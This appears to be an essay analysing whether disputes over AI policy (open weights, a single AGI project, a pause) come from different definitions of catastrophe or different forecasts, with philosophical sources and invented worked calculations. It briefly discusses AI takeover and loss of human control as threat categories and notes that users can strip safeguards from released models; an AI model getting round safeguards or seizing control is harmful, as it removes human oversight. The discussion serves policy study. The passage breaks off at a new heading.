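# Do disputes over AI policy come from different definitions of catastrophe or from different forecasts?

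## Three disputes over AI policy and two explanations for them

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy say they want to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe, but they recommend opposite ways of doing it. Some want developers to publish their most capable models so that anyone can run them, while others think that would be reckless. Some advocate a single government-backed AI project, which others fear more than almost anything else. Campaigners ask for a pause in development, and their critics reply that a pause would make matters worse.

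The two sides in a dispute over AI policy may count different outcomes as catastrophic, or they may fear the same outcomes but disagree about which policies would cause them.

### The dangers and the policies

Three dangers recur in these arguments. Misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Concentration of power means a small group of people using AI to gain lasting, unaccountable control, perhaps through a coup that relies on systems nobody else has. These are separate problems. An AI system that always obeyed its operators would rule out takeover but do nothing about misuse or concentration of power, because the operators might be terrorists or aspiring dictators.

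The first dispute is about open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to turn a request into an answer. A developer can keep them on its own servers or release them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), release lets poorer research groups build on work they could never afford to repeat, lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and lets outsiders look for flaws. But it also lets malicious users strip out the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and nobody can recall the copies. Those copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. So a release can make misuse easier while also preventing a few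 companies or one government from being the only owners of capable AI. Its effect on the chance of takeover is less clear. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, the policy writer Will Rinehart (2024) described about a dozen meetings with people worried about existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent. Some of them thought open models made that risk worse, and others thought openness could be a useful corrective.

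A centralized project would merge the development of the most capable AI models into one national or international effort, usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any intellectual work a person can. With no domestic rivals to beat, the developers would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and a single well-guarded project might be harder to steal from. That could reduce the risks of both AI takeover and misuse. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that a merger could concentrate power dangerously, because no competitor would have comparable systems, fewer independent experts could expose wrongdoing, and the project would become more entangled with the US government. The reduction in takeover risk is also uncertain, since China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own development. The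 essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case for worrying about centralization, but concedes that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown of frontier AI development, by one developer or by many. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and, as *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) recounts, a good deal of anger from people who also work on AI policy. A pause gives people time to learn how to control AI systems before they become more capable. Whether it lowers the chance of takeover depends on who joins. A careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take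 the lead, and in a model of the race toward AGI from the research institute RAND, incentives favor acceleration until the competitors have some way to coordinate. A worldwide halt would avoid that problem, but it would need an authority able to inspect and stop everybody's projects, which could itself become a concentration of power. A pause would also delay any benefits from AI.

### Different catastrophes or different forecasts

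A virologist and a civil-liberties lawyer might disagree about whether a company should release a model's weights. The virologist warns that releasing them will enable any skilled person with a grievance to cause a pandemic, while the lawyer warns that withholding them will give three companies control over the future.

They may agree on every prediction. Both might expect releasing the model to make a deadly attack somewhat more likely and a permanent oligarchy somewhat less likely, and disagree only about which is worse, or about whether an oligarchy that leaves everyone alive and fed is a catastrophe at all. Or they may rank the two outcomes the same way, but the lawyer doubts that this model would help anyone make a pathogen. Their speeches would sound much the same in either case, which makes it hard to infer the source of a disagreement from the positions people take.

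Both kinds of question can appear in one text. Forethought asks how much China would speed up if the United States merged its projects, which is a matter of prediction. It later asks whether to prefer a world where the United States is more likely to beat China to AGI but also more likely to slide into dictatorship. A perfect forecast would supply the probabilities but not settle the choice. On delay, Rinehart holds that if advanced AI reduces mortality, people should accept even large existential risks to get it. His position also combines a forecast about whether AI will reduce mortality with a judgment about how much risk to accept.

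The distinction comes from the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson, who opened *Ethics and Language* (1944) with it. He separated disagreement in belief, where two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where they have wants or preferences that cannot all be satisfied. In one of his examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a mother does not want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway, so better injury statistics would not help settle the dispute, though they would if he thought the game was safe.

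Stevenson expected most disputes to involve both attitudes and beliefs. When a union and a company argue over wages, they want different things, and they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford. But he gave attitudes the leading role. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, attitudes determine which factual disputes are relevant to the conflict, and the conflict ends when the disagreement in attitude is resolved. The union and the company could agree on every figure and still be in dispute because their aims were opposed, but it would end if they came to want the same settlement, even if they still disagreed about the figures. Likewise, two people who both want an AI pause have no dispute about the pause, even if they never agree on when AGI will arrive.

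In his scheme, a disagreement *about* attitudes is a disagreement in belief, though it is easy to mistake for a disagreement in attitude. For example, whether the public would put up with higher electricity prices or a slower flow of new medicines is a factual question about what people want, and a survey can help answer it.

Stevenson tied this distinction to a contested theory of ethics, which holds that moral judgments express attitudes at least as much as they describe anything. The distinction doesn't depend on that theory, because someone who believes there are moral facts can still tell a dispute over how bad a dictatorship would be from a dispute over how likely one is.

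### Why the source of the disagreement matters

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953, the economist Milton Friedman (1966) judged that disinterested citizens, especially in the United States, disagreed about economic policy mainly because they predicted different consequences. He thought progress in economics could in principle bring those predictions together, but wrote that over differences in basic values "men can ultimately only fight". His example was the minimum wage. Supporters and opponents both wanted workers to earn a living wage, but supporters predicted that the law would reduce poverty, and opponents predicted that it would increase poverty by putting people out of work. Friedman allowed that people who agreed on the economic effects might still disagree about the political or social ones. He also noted that his judgment about the source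 of the disagreement was itself a factual claim, to be accepted or rejected on the evidence. The claim that disputes over AI policy come mainly from different forecasts also needs to be tested against the evidence.

If the AI disputes are mostly about forecasts, then experiments, incident records and scored predictions should gradually bring the sides closer. If they are mostly about which outcomes are bad, that work could succeed completely and leave the policy dispute where it was. People would have to argue about the values themselves, strike a bargain or take a vote, and a panel of technical experts would have no special claim to decide for everyone else. ("Fight" is too gloomy a word for this. Unions and companies settle on wages all the time without converting each other.)

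A lasting AI takeover could happen only once, and nobody could use the lesson afterwards. Events can therefore test a forecast of takeover only through its earlier steps, such as whether users strip the safeguards from released models, or whether foreign rivals speed up when a country merges its AI projects. Two people can agree on all of those steps and still disagree about whether a takeover would follow.

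### How likely a catastrophe is, and whether a policy helps

Public argument about AI risk often focuses on the probability of catastrophe, known in the field as p(doom). This measures the level of risk, but a policy argument has to address how the policy would change the expected outcome. The **intervention sign** is the direction of that change, meaning whether a policy or action makes the expected outcome better or worse than it would otherwise be.

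Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent and another puts it at 0.5 percent. Both believe that a certain inspection regime would cut the chance by a fifth, so the first expects it to fall to 40 percent and the second to 0.4 percent. If inspections had no downsides, both should want them. Two other people might both put the chance at 10 percent but disagree about whether to create a centralized project, because one expects it to lower the chance to 8 percent and the other expects it to raise the chance to 12 percent.

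The level of p(doom) does matter when a policy would also do harm. A reduction of ten percentage points might justify years of delayed medicine, while a reduction of a tenth of a point might not. Two people can therefore agree that a pause would make catastrophe less likely and still disagree about its intervention sign, which depends on all of the pause's effects, including the harm. So p(doom) is relevant to someone's policy views, but it can't be used as a stand-in for them.

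In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by two groups with very different forecasts. Three forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect humans to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Both groups endorsed mandatory transparency about safety practices, independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and a rule against giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems. This is decent evidence that people with very different forecasts can want the same policies, but weaker evidence about the three disputes here.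 The gap between the groups concerned how fast and how far AI will develop, not stated probabilities of catastrophe, and none of the shared recommendations deals with open weights, a centralized project or a pause.

Researchers debating open weights already have a term for part of this distinction. They call the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose its marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents marginal risk as one way to judge releases, but warns that a series of releases that each add very little can together add a lot. Two people with the same estimates may therefore reach different verdicts if one considers a single release and the other considers the whole series.

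### How commentators diagnose the disputes

Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* treats the disputes as philosophical. The essay argues that nobody has seen superintelligence or a fully automated economy, so the evidence cannot settle what to expect, and people rely instead on philosophy, political intuition or tribal loyalty. On governance, it describes a split over how to act when little is certain. Some people want rules early because the harm may be irreversible, while others trust courts, standards bodies and experience to deal with specific harms as they appear. This split is hard to place under either of the two explanations because it concerns what to do with an uncertain forecast.

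Rinehart names a mixture of causes. He blames two professional cultures, one in Washington focused on law and one in San Francisco focused on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). He also points to disagreements over when AGI will arrive and what would follow, the habit of quoting probabilities for an undefined "doom", and a preference for precaution that he does not share. Researchers at RAND have worried about definitions too. *Framing the Challenge* aims to move beyond definitional disagreements, and Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, describe debates so polarized that they hinder concrete strategy.

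Polarization over AI policy is also explained as a conflict between two camps. In the stereotype that formed around the 2023 pause letter, one camp cares about present harms such as discrimination and the other about future AI that escapes human control. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* argues against this stereotype, because many people fit neither camp and the two camps share many concerns, including distrust of technology companies. The paper suggests that the camps may differ mainly in their forecasts of how likely AI is to get out of control.

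*Why They Disagree* (2025) also traces disputes over existential risk to different predictions, finding that pessimists and optimists disagree mainly about causal mechanisms and about whether AI's makers can anticipate and control what it does. It does not explain every dispute this way. The argument over AI companions, for instance, mixes causal questions with questions of definition and value. The paper also raises the possibility that disagreements now based on forecasts could become conflicts of identity and value. If they did, an explanation that was once correct could be wrong a few years later.

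## Disputes about the word catastrophe and disputes about what is bad

Rinehart complained that people in AI policy quote probabilities of "doom" without ever defining it. Many writers do define it, or the more formal term "existential catastrophe", but their definitions cover different outcomes. So two people may seem to disagree about values or forecasts when they are only using the same word for different things.

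### What counts under each definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a threat of either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". Such a loss includes stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. It also includes futures in which humanity reaches technological maturity but realizes only a small part of the value it could have, or starts well and later goes to ruin.

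In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, this covers a collapse of civilization with no recovery and what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. He excludes new dark ages, though they would be terrible, unless they permanently destroy that potential.

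Neither definition is much use for a forecasting contest, where every entrant has to predict the same event. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, used numbers of deaths and survivors instead. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In a later study of people who disagreed about AI risk, the institute defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse with no recovery, in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or world population stayed below 1 million, for at least a million continuous years starting before 2100.

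The table applies these definitions to three events: a permanent world dictatorship that keeps people alive and fed, a peaceful loss of control in which AI systems come to run everything but nobody dies, and a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within two years, after which society recovers.

| Definition | Permanent dictatorship | Peaceful loss of human control | Pandemic killing a tenth of humanity |
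|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes, if it blocks technological maturity or wastes most of the future's value | Only if the AI systems do the same | No |
| Ord | Yes, if the world it creates has little or no value | Only if the world gets stuck in a terrible form | No |
| Tournament, "catastrophe" | No | No | Yes |
| Tournament, "extinction" | No | No | No |
| Institute's later study | No | No | No |

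None of these definitions counts both the dictatorship and the pandemic as catastrophes. World output in 2022 was roughly $100 trillion, so a regime could destroy 98 percent of the economy without causing a catastrophe under the institute's later definition.

A peaceful loss of human control might not be a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because he uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life originating on Earth. Machines could then be humanity's successors, and what matters is what they do with that position. His example of a bad outcome is a rich and capable civilization of machines without consciousness, where nobody enjoys the wealth. Greaves (2023) goes further in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions. Even if unconscious AI replaced humanity, she writes, that need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then created large numbers of other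 beings with good lives. Someone who thinks human control matters in itself will find both views hard to accept.

Two people with the same forecasts can report very different risks of catastrophe if they define the word differently. Suppose both put the chance of extinction this century at 2 percent and the chance of a terrible, permanent dictatorship at another 10 percent. The one who uses Ord's definition reports a 12 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and the one who uses the institute's definition reports 2 percent.

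### Taking the word away

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to check whether a dispute is only about words. He starts with William James's story about people who disagree over whether a man circling a tree goes round a squirrel that keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel in the sense that he passes to its north, east, south and west, but not in the sense that he gets behind it. Once somebody separates these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

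To run the test, the parties stop using the contested word and its obvious synonyms, and try to restate their dispute without them. They look for a claim they still disagree about, where agreeing on it would lead them to agree on the original question. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly real, and they can argue about that claim directly. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. If the new claim contains another word whose meaning may be in dispute, they ban that word too and repeat the test. A shortcut for disputes over definitions is to replace "catastrophe" with "catastrophe-1" and "catastrophe-2", one for each side's meaning, and ask whether anyone still disagrees about either.

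Suppose Mara says a stable, AI-backed world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, and Tom says it would not. A referee bans the words "existential", "catastrophe" and "doom", and asks them what they expect to happen and what they would give up to prevent it.

They may both expect the regime to last forever, think it would be nearly as bad as everybody dying, and be willing to give up as much as each other to prevent it. In that case they disagree only about how to use the phrase, which Tom reserves for extinction, and neither has a reason to change any policy view.

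But suppose they agree that the regime would last forever and keep people healthy. Mara would accept a 20 percent chance of extinction to escape it, because she thinks a future nobody can ever change has lost most of what made it worth having. Tom would refuse even a 1 percent chance, because he thinks billions of tolerable lives are vastly better than none. They disagree about how bad the regime is compared with extinction, and better forecasts of its behavior would not resolve that.

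Or they might both consider a permanent dictatorship about as bad as extinction, but Tom expects this one to fall within a century, when the ruler dies and the heirs turn on each other. Mara replies that automated police don't defect. Bostrom also suggests that surveillance everywhere and chemical manipulation of people's brains might make a regime impossible to overthrow. Tom and Mara now disagree only about a forecast. They had both accepted the word "stable" without asking how long it meant, a question historians and engineers could help them answer.

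A real pair would probably find that their dispute was partly verbal and partly substantive, which Chalmers allows for. He also points out that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair of people and substantive for another, so no one can dismiss the argument over AI dictatorship as "just semantics" in general. Settling that argument would not settle a policy, because Mara and Tom could agree about everything in the dictatorship and still disagree about whether a centralized AI project would bring it about.

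The test works less well for moral words. If the referee also bans "bad", "worse" and "ought", Mara and Tom may have no way left to state their disagreement about value, even though it remains. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, one over a concept too basic to put in plainer terms, and he warns against treating it as verbal. Asking how much extinction risk each would accept avoids some of this difficulty, because they can answer with a number. Vermeulen (2018) argues in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, also miss some merely verbal disputes.

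Chalmers also describes merely verbal agreement, where people endorse the same sentence but mean different things by it. "We all want to prevent an AI catastrophe" is a likely example.

### Why people go on arguing about the label

Even if Mara and Tom discover that they differ only over the word, they may have good reason to keep arguing. Chalmers gives "torture" and "terrorism" as examples of words that can be worth arguing over. A philosopher can easily separate the senses of "torture", but whether a community calls an interrogation method torture may greatly affect how people judge it.

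In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that people who seem to be disputing a fact are often tacitly disputing which concept to use, sometimes without realizing it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. Landrum discusses a stock example, whether the champion racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Two sports fans could know everything relevant about the horse and still disagree, and their disagreement would matter if they were voting on a list of the century's greatest athletes.

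The label "existential catastrophe" can matter much more than a place on that list. Bostrom's rule of thumb for altruists, maxipok, is to maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. By that standard, a pandemic that killed 800 million people would be OK so long as humanity recovered. His reason is the number of people who could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it, it could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> more lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom doesn't treat maxipok as an absolute principle, but he worries that money meant for existential risks will be spent on disasters that pose little or no existential risk. A funder who accepts this reasoning would give a problem outside the definition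 very little priority compared with one inside it.

So people who worry about dictatorship have a practical interest in how others use the term. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page already gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a similar case for including genocide. It argues that perpetrators try to remake the human condition permanently, which would satisfy Bostrom's definition, and asks why Bostrom doesn't recognize this. That stretches the definition, which concerns the potential of intelligent life as a whole, but the underlying complaint is about which horrors deserve attention, and the definition can't settle that.

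People in such a negotiation may differ in their values or in their forecasts. Mara may want dictatorship included because she thinks preventing it deserves as much money as preventing extinction. Tom may agree but still oppose including it, because he predicts that a broader label would attract hundreds of loosely related projects and leave less money for both causes.

### Describing and condemning at once

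A more serious objection is that the separation can't be made at all, because "catastrophe" describes an event and condemns it at the same time. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the general argument in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), using the word "cruel". A historian can call a king cruel to explain a rebellion, and a parent can call a teacher cruel to condemn him. Some philosophers had tried to split such words into a neutral description and an added expression of disapproval. Putnam replied that nobody can state the neutral part without using "cruel" or a synonym. "Causes great suffering" doesn't work, because surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anesthetics but were not usually cruel. If "catastrophe" is the same kind of word, dividing a dispute about catastrophe into facts and values looks hopeless.

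Bostrom concedes that existential risk is a partly evaluative notion and compares it to democracy. Anyone can see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but deciding whether some real governments are democracies requires a judgment about what democracy ought to involve.

Still, the parties can drop the word "catastrophe" and list outcomes instead, so they don't need a neutral translation of it. They could list, for example, 800 million people dying within five years, no country holding a contested election for 200 years, or AI systems commanding every army. Putnam's argument about "cruel" doesn't prevent people from forecasting each outcome and then saying separately how bad it would be.

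Values do affect the choice of which items a definition includes. The institute's definition of collapse mentions dollars and people but not freedom, and no forecast required that omission. Greaves notes that anyone who replaces an evaluative definition with a more descriptive one picks out the cases they believe are important, based on their own values and view of the facts. Someone with different beliefs may find that the new definition misses the point. Bostrom's stagnation category shows how this can happen. Its criterion is purely descriptive, so a regime that kept everyone happy but forbade advanced technology forever would count as an existential catastrophe, even though many people would call it a success.

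The omission matters when researchers use the list to explain a policy dispute. Recall the virologist and the lawyer arguing over whether a company should release a model's weights. If a questionnaire asks only about mass death, they may give identical answers, and the lawyer's fear of a permanent oligarchy never appears. The lawyer would look like someone who doesn't worry about catastrophe, or who supports the release out of carelessness. A partial remedy is to let each side add outcomes until neither thinks the list leaves out something important. This keeps values in the selection but stops one side's values from making it alone. (The wording of each item can still affect the answers, and a definition still treats everything on the list as equally bad and everything off it as not bad at all.)

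Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would make such disagreements easier to discuss. With a descriptive definition, people with different values could agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad those events are, while with an evaluative one they could agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She thinks neither situation is clearly better.

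### Forecasts inside the definitions

Calling a loss "permanent" or "unrecoverable" involves a forecast, because nobody can observe permanence when a regime takes power. In one of Greaves's examples, AI makes a world dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably keeps hoping for a successful revolt. If an existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss, one has already happened in this example, but nearly everyone living through it would say that it might not have.

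In another example, the regime is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, that 1 percent chance keeps humanity's potential intact, so the dictatorship doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves rejects this reading, partly because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. She suggests that either 50 or 90 percent would be a reasonable threshold.

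A simplified version shows where the forecast enters. Give extinction a value of 0 and a free future a value of 1, and assume that people would have had the free future if the dictatorship had not taken over. Let *w* be the value of a future in which the dictatorship lasts, and *q* the probability that people overthrow it and get the free future back. The fraction of expected value lost in the takeover is then

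(1 − *q*) × (1 − *w*).

Mara puts *q* at 0.01 and *w* at 0, so for her the takeover destroys 99 percent of the expected value. Tom also puts *w* at 0, but he thinks the chance of overthrow is 0.6, so his expected loss is 40 percent. A third person, Lena, agrees with Mara about the chance of overthrow but thinks life under the regime would be worth 0.6 of life in freedom, so her expected loss is just under 40 percent. With the threshold at one half, Tom and Lena both deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Someone who saw only their verdicts could not tell that Tom's rests on a forecast and Lena's on a value judgment.

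Requiring a catastrophe to be permanent can also involve a prediction about how bad brief events could be. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures more people this century than anyone would expect to live after the year 2200. Then the sadist dies and life returns to normal. This could be as bad as extinction, but it isn't permanent. Greaves is willing to exclude the case because she considers it unrealistic and wants to keep attention on the cases of real concern.

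The institute replaced "unrecoverable" with a million years, which is precise but hard to forecast. Bostrom observes that one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilization, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why they wouldn't. Two forecasters could agree on the chance that AI wrecks civilization but disagree about whether the survivors' descendants would ever rebuild it, and their answers would look like a disagreement about AI. Survey designers could avoid this by asking for the chance that the collapse or dictatorship begins, then the chance that it lasts more than 50 years and more than 500, and then how bad each version would be. An opponent of a centralized project could say which of those probabilities the merger would raise.

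## Calculating what each side would conclude from the other's inputs

Suppose two people agree on a list of outcomes and what they mean. Each can then write down how much a policy would change the probability of each outcome, and how bad that outcome would be. These numbers are enough to work out whether that person should support the policy. Each person can also redo the calculation with some of the other's numbers, which helps show whether they disagree because of their forecasts or their values.

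The calculation is a sum over the outcomes on the list:

change in expected harm = Σ (*p*<sub>with</sub> − *p*<sub>without</sub>) × *w*

The two probabilities are conditional forecasts of how likely the outcome is with the policy and without it. The badness weight *w* measures how bad the outcome is compared with the others. The intervention sign is the sign of the total, and a plus means that the policy does more harm than good.

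The outcomes have to be mutually exclusive so that no future is counted twice. If terrorists use a released model to kill millions and a general uses the emergency to seize permanent power, that future can go under misuse, under concentration of power, or on a line of its own, but in only one of those places. Futures in which none of the listed outcomes happens get a weight of zero and drop out. Benefits such as cheaper research can be included with negative weights, though the example below leaves them out. Only the proportions between the weights affect the sign of the total, because doubling every weight just doubles the total.

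### An invented dispute over a release

Ana and Ben are invented, and so are their numbers. They disagree about whether a company should release the weights of its newest model. These weights are unrelated to badness weights. Changes in probability are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's badness weight | Ben's forecast | Ben's badness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | +1.0 | 30 | +0.2 | 30 |
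| AI takeover | +0.2 | 100 | +0.1 | 100 |
| Concentration of power | −1.0 | 20 | −2.0 | 80 |

Ana and Ben both expect the release to make misuse and takeover more likely and concentration of power less likely, but they disagree about how much. They agree on how bad misuse and takeover would be. Ana thinks permanent rule by an unaccountable few would be a fifth as bad as permanent rule by machines, while Ben thinks it would be nearly as bad.

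Ana's total is (1.0 × 30) + (0.2 × 100) − (1.0 × 20) = +30, so she opposes the release. Ben's is (0.2 × 30) + (0.1 × 100) − (2.0 × 80) = −144, so he supports it. Since each extra percentage point of takeover risk adds 100 to either total, Ana regards the release as about as harmful as a 0.3-point increase in takeover risk, while Ben regards it as about as beneficial as a 1.44-point decrease.

In a swap calculation, one side keeps its own forecasts and takes the other side's badness weights, or the reverse. There are four combinations:

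| | Ana's badness weights | Ben's badness weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecasts | +30 | −30 |
| Ben's forecasts | −24 | −144 |

Ana would change sides if she accepted either Ben's forecasts or his badness weights. Ben would change sides only if he accepted both of Ana's. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the matter in dispute, so Ana has two, one about facts and one about values. Neither is a crux for Ben by itself, because he would still support the release if he accepted only Ana's forecasts (−30) or only her weights (−24). His conclusion follows from his numbers as properly as hers does, though an onlooker might call him stubborn.

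The question of whether a dispute is about forecasts or values can therefore have a different answer for each person in it. A mediator might change Ana's mind by discussing either topic, but would have to discuss both to change Ben's.

Ana could also accept Ben's forecasts one at a time. If she accepts only his lower estimate of misuse, her total falls to +6 and she still opposes the release. If she accepts only his forecast for concentration of power, it falls to +10. Accepting both takes her to −14, and she changes her mind. No single forecast of Ben's is enough, so a study that fully persuaded her about, say, whether released models help people make pathogens could still leave her opposed. Ben is much further from changing his mind. To oppose the release while keeping his badness weights and his other forecasts, he would have to believe that it cuts the risk of concentrated power by less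 than 0.2 points, and even Ana puts the cut at 1.0.

### How much of the gap comes from each input

The gap between Ana's total and Ben's is 174. One way to calculate what percentage of it comes from forecasts is to start from Ana's numbers, replace them with Ben's in two steps, and see how far the total moves at each step. The percentage depends on which step comes first.

| Order | Due to forecasts | Due to badness weights | Total |
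|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts changed first | −54 | −120 | −174 |
| Badness weights changed first | −114 | −60 | −174 |
| Average of the two | −84 | −90 | −174 |

The share of the gap that each input explains depends on which is swapped first, and neither order is more correct. Badness weights account for more than two thirds of the gap in one order, while forecasts account for almost two thirds in the other.

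The difficulty comes from the line for concentration of power, where Ana and Ben disagree about both inputs. The benefit on that line is the cut in probability multiplied by the badness weight, which is 1 × 20 = 20 for Ana and 2 × 80 = 160 for Ben. Starting from Ana's inputs, switching only the cut in probability to Ben's adds 20, and switching only the weight adds 60. Switching both adds 140, which is 60 more than the two separate changes combined. Whichever input changes second gets credit for that extra 60. Averaging the two orders splits it equally. Game theorists call this method the Shapley value, and it is a respectable convention, but other splits are possible.

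The shares also depend on which outcome is set at 100. Ana and Ben both set takeover at 100 and scored everything else against it. Suppose they set concentration of power at 100 instead and keep all their proportions. Ana's badness weights become 150 for misuse and 500 for takeover, and Ben's become 37.5 and 125. All four combinations keep their signs, at +150, −37.5, −120 and −180. But the averages are now about −206 for forecasts and −124 for badness weights, so forecasts account for the larger share even though neither person's opinions have changed.

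So a statement like "60 percent of this dispute is about values" means little without the order in which the inputs were swapped and the measure used. The signs in the four-way table don't depend on either. They support definite claims, such as "Ana would switch if she accepted Ben's forecasts," though the calculation can still mislead in other ways, for instance when a badness weight includes a hidden forecast.

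### Break-even weights

Few people could say whether an oligarchy is 20 percent or 35 percent as bad as a takeover, but often they don't need to. On Ana's forecasts, misuse and takeover contribute +50 to the total and each unit of badness assigned to concentration of power subtracts 1, so the total changes sign when that badness weight reaches 50. On Ben's forecasts, misuse and takeover contribute only +16 and each unit subtracts 2, so the sign changes at 8.

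Ana therefore only has to judge whether concentration of power is more than half as bad as takeover, which is easier than putting an exact figure on it. If she is sure that it is no more than half as bad, she should oppose the release. Ben should support the release if he thinks concentration of power is more than 8 percent as bad as takeover.

The break-even weights also show when the two would agree. Despite their different forecasts, both would support the release if they shared a badness weight above 50, and both would oppose it if they shared one below 8. Between 8 and 50, a range that includes Ana's own figure of 20, the forecasts alone would divide them.

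When someone can't state badness weights even roughly, a researcher may be able to infer them. The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond pioneered a method for this, which Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. The researcher shows a person many cases that differ in several features, asks for an overall judgment of each, and fits an equation whose coefficients measure how heavily each feature counted. In an early study, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. Hammond fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between the predictions and the judgments was 0.85.

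A researcher could show Ana several dozen invented futures with different chances of misuse, takeover and concentration of power, ask her to rate them, and fit a weighted sum to her ratings. The clinicians' judgments suggest that such a simple equation can predict a person's answers, though Hammond later admitted that he had relied too heavily on this type of equation to model how people combine information. Predicting Ana's answers also wouldn't show that she endorses the weights behind them. Hammond had the patients' IQ scores, so he could discover that some clinicians were relying on signs unrelated to intelligence. There is no comparable measure of how bad an oligarchy is. The equation might be most useful if the researcher showed it to Ana and asked whether she stands by it.

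### Replacing the weights with a definition

An outcome definition is a set of badness weights in which every weight is 0 or 1. With those weights, the formula gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability of an outcome that the definition counts as a catastrophe.

| Outcomes counted as catastrophe | Ana's forecasts | Ben's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Takeover and concentration of power | −0.8 | −1.9 |
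| Takeover and misuse | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| All three | +0.2 | −1.7 |

Suppose Ana starts by counting only takeover as a catastrophe. The release then makes catastrophe more likely, by 0.2 points. When she widens the definition to include concentration of power, the release makes catastrophe less likely, by 0.8 points. When she then adds misuse, the release again makes catastrophe more likely, by 0.2 points. The sign has flipped twice, although no forecast has changed. It would not have flipped if she had added misuse before concentration of power. So you can't tell whether someone will support or oppose open weights just from knowing that their definition of catastrophe is broad.

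If "catastrophe" covered only takeover and misuse, Ben would agree with Ana that the release makes it more likely. They would give the same answer on a questionnaire that used this definition, but Ben would still campaign for the release. Ana can also appear inconsistent. If the questionnaire counts only takeover and concentration of power, she will answer that the release makes catastrophe less likely, but she will still oppose the release because she cares about misuse.

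Including all three outcomes avoids these omissions but still treats them as equally bad, which neither Ana nor Ben believes. On Ana's forecasts, the total is only +0.2 because a rise of 1.2 points and a fall of 1.0 nearly cancel. If she lowered her forecast for misuse from +1.0 to +0.7, the total would drop to −0.1. With her own badness weights, the same revision would only lower her total from +30 to +21. A small change in forecast can reverse her answer under this definition because concentration of power counts as heavily as takeover, five times as heavily as she thinks it deserves.

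### Police bullets in Denver

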